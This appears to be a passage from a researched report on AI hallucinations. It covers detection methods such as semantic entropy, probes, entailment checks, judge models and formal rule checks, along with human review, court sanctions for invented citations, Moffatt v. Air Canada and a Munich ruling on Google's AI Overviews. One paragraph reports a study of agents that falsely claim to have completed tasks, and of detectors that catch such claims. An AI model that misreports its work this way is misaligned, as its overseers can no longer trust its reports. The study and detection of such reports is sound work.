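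Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, scored 0.69. *HalluScan* (2026) also found that semantic entropy was the best method it tested, but with an AUROC of only 0.688.

The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If the assistant learned the airline's old rule and outputs "90 days" five times, the entropy is 0 and the outdated answer passes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to any check that relies only on agreement.

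Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that the service has to generate several answers and compare their meanings, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each group of answers that share a meaning, so they need all 45 comparisons only when every answer means something different. *HalluScan* estimates that sending 40% of questions to a lighter entailment test would cut the average computation by a factor of about 1.7 and lower the AUROC to 0.634.

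### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from this activity, which avoids repeated sampling. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

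For training data, Obeso and colleagues had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each name, date or similar item as supported or not. The simplest probe takes the activity $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$, from a layer near the end of the network, and calculates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

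The probe learns $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of the item may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version of the probe also trains small adapters that change the model's internal activity.

The table shows the share of invented or wrong items in Llama 3.3 70B's answers that each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct items.

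| Answers | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The probes were clearly better, but the 10% false alarm rate applies to each item. If false alarms were independent, a reply with 20 correct names and dates would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one. The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

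Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as a token's score passed a threshold and replacing the reply with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, reducing errors by a meaningful amount meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real services. The probes also do not specifically target false connections between real things, so a real fee attached to the wrong fare might pass.

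*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a similar early warning on LLaDA, a model that fills in its whole answer over many steps. The detector caught 66% to 88% of errors, depending on the question set, when allowed to flag up to 30% of correct answers. At that limit, a service with 50 wrong answers in 1,000 could flag 285 correct ones. According to the paper, using a small classifier doesn't keep the whole system's computation low, because this detector needs several generations for each question.

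An airline that rents a proprietary model cannot usually read its activations, but it could run the finished answer through an open model that has a probe. In tests on five open models, a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on answers from its own model. But probes did worse on text from larger models, and the largest model tested had 70 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest proprietary models.

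Using an open model's token probabilities as a substitute is less promising. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the substitute's uncertainty rather than the original model's. Manakul and colleagues found that the substitute worked noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities.

### Comparing the answer with retrieved text

A service that uses retrieval already has passages to check its answers against. Software can split an answer into claims and give each one, along with the passages, to an entailment model, which estimates whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

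The third outcome, neither support nor contradiction, matters for invented details. If the policy page does not mention a fee, it does not contradict a reply that promises a refund for a 25-dollar fee. One version of SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model but compares only support with contradiction. To catch an invented fee, the airline would have to flag every claim that the passages do not support, including harmless remarks unless the software removed them first.

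*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives some indication of how accurate such tools are. It used SummaC, which is built on entailment models, to compare answers from two small language models with reference answers. SummaC flagged about 95% of the answers that GPT-4o mini had judged wrong, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were ones GPT-4o mini had judged correct. The reference answers were short, so SummaC might do better with full passages.

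An entailment test cannot show that a passage is out of date, so the answer "90 days" would pass if the search had returned the airline's old policy page.

### A second model as judge

A general language model can do the same comparison if it receives the question, the answer and the passages. It can also follow detailed instructions, for example to ignore greetings but check every number.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, people labelled 200 answers as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o mini, which had the reference answers, flagged 96% of the incorrect ones, and 74% of the answers it flagged were incorrect. The sample deliberately included many answers on which two automatic scoring methods disagreed, so typical answers may be easier to judge. But a deployed service has no reference answer for most questions, which makes judging harder.

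*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report completing a task when they have not. It compared a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a small classifier that uses word patterns. When each method could flag 10% of the agents' runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false reports. The judge caught 13%, only slightly more than the roughly 10% that flagging runs at random would have caught.

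The classifier was also 3,300 times faster, although half of its flags were false alarms. It may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, so operators would have to test it on their own conversations. Each method caught some errors that the other missed, but combining them helped only modestly.

### Checking against formal rules

Rules about refunds or baggage often have exact conditions, so software can test some answers by logic. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells such a check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes these steps:

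1. The operator uploads a document with its rules.
2. Language models turn the document into logical rules and a list of variables. For the airline, these could be the ticket type and the number of days since purchase.
3. Staff review the rules and test them on sample questions and answers.
4. When the service is running, language models translate each question and reply into values for the variables.
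5. Logic software determines whether the reply follows from the rules, contradicts them or leaves out a condition.

If the assistant tells a customer who bought a ticket 40 days ago that a refund is still possible, the reply contradicts the 30-day rule. The check reports the contradiction and the rule involved, but does not block the reply. The operator's own software must then rewrite the reply, ask the customer for more information or send the reply unchanged.

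The logic is exact, but the check may mistranslate text into logic. The guarantee also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, the check might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake. The check supports only US English and needs the complete reply, so the service cannot show text as the model writes it. Adding variables lengthens the delay, and AWS charges for every request.

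In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how many wrong answers the product catches. A check that approved everything would recognise 100% of correct answers. Experts who spoke to ITPro for *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* cautioned that the product would not prevent every hallucination.

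Translating a rule twice independently does not guarantee that either translation is right. *FCP* (2026) tested this approach on code written by language models. In one task, a gift card could hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The program had to reject any load that would take the card over the limit, but the instructions did not specify whether the bonus counted. Read literally, they required the program to accept a $495.01 load, even though the bonus would push the balance over $500.

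Both translations counted the bonus towards the limit and rejected that load. Because the translations agreed, the system issued three false certificates of correctness, along with 87 true ones across the code tests. A revised rule removed the false certificates and kept 84 of the true ones. The system had already marked the phrase as ambiguous, which suggests that an airline should have staff settle ambiguous rules rather than rely on agreement between translations.

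Logic software can also produce the answer itself. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into logic once. For each question, a smaller model then extracted the facts, such as the weight of each bag, and a solver calculated the answer.

On 300 questions about airline ticket and baggage costs, the method was right 94% to 100% of the time with the three larger models tested. The same models scored at most 38% with the policy in the prompt. With a model of 8 billion weights, the method scored 61%, because the solver can only use the facts the model extracts correctly. The method also needed about a tenth as many tokens per question.

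The results were much weaker for income tax, at 31% with all four models. Since changing the model made no difference, the translated rules were probably incomplete. The method did not consistently improve results on workplace conduct rules, where the hard part is judging what happened. Even the baggage rules were ambiguous for 94 of the 300 questions because they did not specify which bag travelled free, so Nair and colleagues told the solver to choose the cheapest option.

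### What detectors actually detect

Many published scores for detectors depend on flawed labels. Researchers often use a measure called ROUGE to compare an answer with a reference answer, and count it as a hallucination if the two share too few words. A correct answer in different words can therefore count as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that long answers got low ROUGE scores whether or not they were true.

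The paper rescored existing detectors using labels from GPT-4o mini. One detector measures perplexity, on the assumption that an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. For Mistral 7B on one question set, this detector's AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a fall of 45.9%, but it calculates the percentage from the lower score. The fall is about 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy was among the more stable methods.

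Answer length alone detected wrong answers nearly as well as semantic entropy, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. An operator should therefore ask whether a computationally intensive check does better than counting words. However, the new labels were also flawed, because they included refusals as hallucinations.

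Kim and colleagues examined that problem by re-evaluating 14 detection and correction methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used their re-elicitation test to separate confabulations, which no rewording corrects, from semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty. The table gives the average risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the seven uncertainty-based detectors.

| Type of error | Without an invitation to admit doubt | With the invitation |
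|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model responded that it did not know the answer. They missed 34.2% of confabulations when the test had no instruction inviting the model to express doubt, and 50.4% when the instruction was included. The confabulations that remained with the instruction were errors on which the model never expressed doubt.

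Kim and colleagues count the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, but some of those scores may have correctly flagged confident errors. Their labels cover every wording of a question, while the detectors scored only the reply to the original wording. The detectors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the 50.4% average, so an operator cannot assume that a particular detector would miss half.

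Consistency across answers worked best for correcting semantic illusions, and the model's internal activity was the best uncertainty signal for detecting confabulations. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, while the others corrected almost none.

### Checks in running services

Published accounts of live checks tend to report delay more fully than accuracy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that tests whether interactions stay within the limits set for an agent. On one processor, 90% of checks took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested. The slowest 1% took longer than that once the load reached 30 requests per second.

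The system records how often it blocks something, but its developers warn that this is not an error rate. If a check blocks 13.5% of answers, the airline cannot tell from that number whether the check blocked 40 wrong answers in every 1,000 or none. To find out, the airline needs people to label a sample.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a daily check for plausible-looking failures in a live agent service. Because it ran only once a day, the check could shorten the time an error went unnoticed but could not stop a user from receiving it. It raised no flags in 12 days, so the researchers could not calculate the share of flags that were correct, as they had planned. The check caused no false alarms during the trial and added no language-model costs. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures of this kind, but the trial did not establish that the check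 would find such failures sooner.

An airline cannot tell from these accounts how many errors a check would catch in its own service. To measure that, it has to examine answers that passed as well as those the check flagged. In the example with 1,000 answers, 10 of the 865 that passed are wrong, so a random sample of 200 of them would contain only about two errors. To estimate the catch rate with any precision, the airline would need a much larger sample, or a separate test in which staff plant known errors and count how many the check finds.

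## Human review, warnings and responsibility

If 10 wrong answers in 1,000 get past the airline's automatic check, only a reader can still catch them. In a support chat that reader is usually the customer, while in law or consulting it is a professional whose name goes on the text.

### How readers respond to false answers

A customer can doubt an answer and still rely on it. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consulting firm, describes a literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that separates three steps that earlier research often treated as one. Scepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification means consulting another source, and reliance means using the answer in a decision. A warning beside the airline's chat window might make customers more sceptical of "60 days", but it helps only if they then read the policy page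 or decide not to act on the answer.

False answers can influence people who already have other information. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 people in one preregistered experiment and 242 in another chose a medication after reviewing standard information and receiving an AI reply. The replies contained hallucinations of varying severity. In the first experiment, more severe hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed a drug's onset against its duration.

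*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 study of trust in shopping assistants, led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had encountered AI errors while shopping online. They then gave 590 people from the same countries a short scenario in which an assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination.

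Participants who saw the hallucinated recommendation scored 4.48 on average on a measure of violated expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. Participants with higher scores checked more, were more sceptical, rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product. In a model that included trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

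These results describe reactions to a bad recommendation in a written scenario, so they do not show what share of errors shoppers would notice in a real store. They also suggest that steady use of an assistant gives its operator poor evidence that its answers are right, because customers who never notice an error have no reason to lose trust.

The researchers also showed a transparency cue about the system to randomly selected participants. The cue did not significantly reduce how much a hallucination violated their expectations. People who perceived the system as more transparent reacted differently, but they rated its transparency after the scenario, so their reaction may have influenced the rating. In the interviews, consumers generally cared more about changes that would prevent the next false answer than about apologies and broad explanations.

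Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required many services to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Such a notice cannot correct a wrong refund window or, as Nordqvist points out, a wrong product specification.

The tone of a reply can also matter. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024), participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They were less susceptible to its errors when its tone was polite rather than neutral.

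Checking can also mislead people. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites earlier research in which web searches helped people when the results were mostly accurate, but sometimes led to worse decisions when the results contained misinformation. A customer who checks "90 days" on a travel blog that still gives the airline's old rule will become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Invented cases in court filings

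Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check than shoppers do. They are responsible for what they sign, a judge can fine or suspend them, and the opposing side benefits from finding their mistakes. An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch, because it will not appear in a legal database.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such errors. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

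Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but the database does not include all fake citations or count sanctions. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer.

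The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from Willison's blog post about the database, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and the second from another post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The list grew by about 3.8 cases a day between the first two dates and about 5.0 a day between the last two. Part of this growth may reflect older decisions that Charlotin found later.

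US entries that involve a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by October 10. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465, more than twice the total for 2025.

### Whether sanctions have slowed the problem

In June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT invented. Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but later called that hope naive.

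Penalties have become common since then, but most are modest. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list a professional sanction. A separate field lists a sum of money for 158 of the 587. The median is $3,000, though some of these sums are legal fees rather than fines. The largest is $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the court found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the legal claims they supported did not count as a correction.

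These figures give no sign that sanctions have slowed the problem, but they don't rule out that possibility. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number has grown faster than the database, the share with invented citations may have fallen. Judges and opponents may also have become better at spotting invented citations.

The penalties may also give lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors quickly than to spend an extra hour checking citations that will probably be correct. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar remark in June when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

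Some courts have tried to make lawyers confirm that they checked their filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. The court that decided *Fletcher* had considered a circuit-wide AI certification rule but declined to adopt one. Lawyers are already responsible for the accuracy of what they sign, so a certificate mainly reminds them of an existing duty.

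### How review failed

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a case in which training and policies did not prevent errors in a lawyer's filing. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in the filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

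In a Delaware case, a second reader did not keep invented authorities out of a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three attorneys in breach of conduct rules over the brief. One of them, the local counsel, had received it at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two.

Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised software. In an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal assistant sold under the Westlaw name, and the court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers. Most entries for US lawyers in the database do not establish which tool produced the error. Vaquill found the tool marked "Implied" in 321 of the 587 entries and "Unidentified" in 145.

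Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that invented citations are the most common error, but that false quotations and misrepresented precedents are also frequent. The last two take longer to catch because the cited case exists, so a reviewer has to open it and read the relevant passage. Some errors concern facts rather than law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in that case.

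The database is strong evidence that people do not always review output, even when they have a duty to. It is weaker evidence of how well people catch errors when they do look, because many of these lawyers apparently never opened the cases they cited. It also omits every filing in which a lawyer found the invented citation in time.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a A$439,000 government report. According to dustincoledata's *Why do AI models hallucinate*, the report cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed invented quotations to a federal judge, whose name it misspelled. The same newsletter reports that EY and KPMG withdrew reports in 2026 after most of the citations in them turned out to be faulty.

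### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When nobody catches an error in time, a court may have to decide who pays for it. The best-known decision about a chatbot concerns an airline refund.

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could request the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

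The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page on the airline's site. That page said the policy did not apply to requests made after travel, which contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

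Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

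The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

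Human review is fallible even in a careful written judgment. Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, but the damages contain two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The ticket prices add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 in the decision, and the reduced fare for the first flight comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. The damages should have been C$670.88.

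The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although the case is often cited as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply could have come from an expired rule or a badly written script. The cause made no difference to the question of responsibility, because the tribunal considered only whether the airline had taken reasonable care over what it told customers. As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

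### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Moffatt was a customer of the company that gave the wrong answer, but in a German case from 2026, the people harmed had not asked the question.

A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary complained about Google's AI Overviews. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On January 20 and 26, 2026, the overviews for this search began with "yes". They linked the publishers to scams and to companies the publishers had no connection with, and one overview included claims about subscription traps and frequent name changes. The overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

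The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On February 10, the same search still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on February 24.

On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected the publishers' request for two statements. The publishers had not shown that the one about working with a debt collector was false, and the other did not appear in either overview.

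The main dispute was whether the overviews were Google's own statements. Under German case law, a search engine that only helps people find other sites' content has to act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also applied to its overviews. The court disagreed for several reasons:

- The overviews summarised and evaluated the search results in their own words and structure, and ended with advice on what to do.
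- They contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, without contacting the owners of those pages.
- The publishers could not sue those owners over claims that the owners had never made, so the narrower rule would have left a gap in their protection.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that liability for a statement normally remains even if users could disprove it through further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which has to stand on its own because many people read nothing else. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

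The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That description is reasonable for most overviews, but not for this one, because the false connection did not come from any linked page. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google had announced it would appeal.

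A Berlin court reached a different result on June 1, when it rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the court saw the AI answers as a new way to present content from other websites. The rulings differ on whether an overview is the search company's own content. They do not conflict on every point, because the perfume company relied on trademark and competition law, while the publishers relied on the right to protect their reputation.

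The Munich court also considered whether the duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. The judgment is an order to stop, not an award of damages, so it does not make Google pay for false overviews that nobody has reported.

### What liability changes for an operator

Neither decision accepted the argument that the reader could have checked, so an operator cannot count on a link to shift responsibility for a wrong answer. A prominent warning might carry more weight in Germany, since the Munich court noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. But the court's remark about usefulness suggests that a warning strong enough to excuse the operator would also make the service less useful.

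The effect of liability on an operator's incentives depends on how often people make claims. Suppose a correct automatic answer saves an airline C$5 and a wrong one costs it C$812, the amount Moffatt won. If every wrong answer led to such an award, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99.4% likely to be right. If one in 50 did, the average cost of a wrong answer would be about C$16, and the threshold would drop to about 76%. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a few hundred dollars for more than a year, which most customers would not do. Liability alone may therefore justify much less caution than the harm to customers would.

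Both companies responded to complaints. Air Canada noted the problem so that it could update its chatbot. Google's later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But these were repairs to individual answers, and two cases are too few to show how operators in general respond. The Munich court considered Google's repair insufficient because the overviews varied from search to search and Google could not rule out that its software would produce the old statements again. To rule this out, an operator would need an output check that blocks the statements whenever the model generates them.

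The court suggested another kind of output check, in which Google would compare its overviews with their sources. This would probably have caught the false connection between the companies, because none of the linked pages supported it.

Good records can help an operator defend itself. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it did not submit, and the tribunal rejected that defence. The airline also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. In Munich, Google did not show that it had checked the statements. In both cases, the evidence of what the service had told people came from screenshots and printouts that the injured side had kept. An airline that logs its replies and the passages they were based on, and keeps its test results, could at least show what it told the customer and what care it took. The log would also help a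 customer prove that the airline gave the wrong answer.
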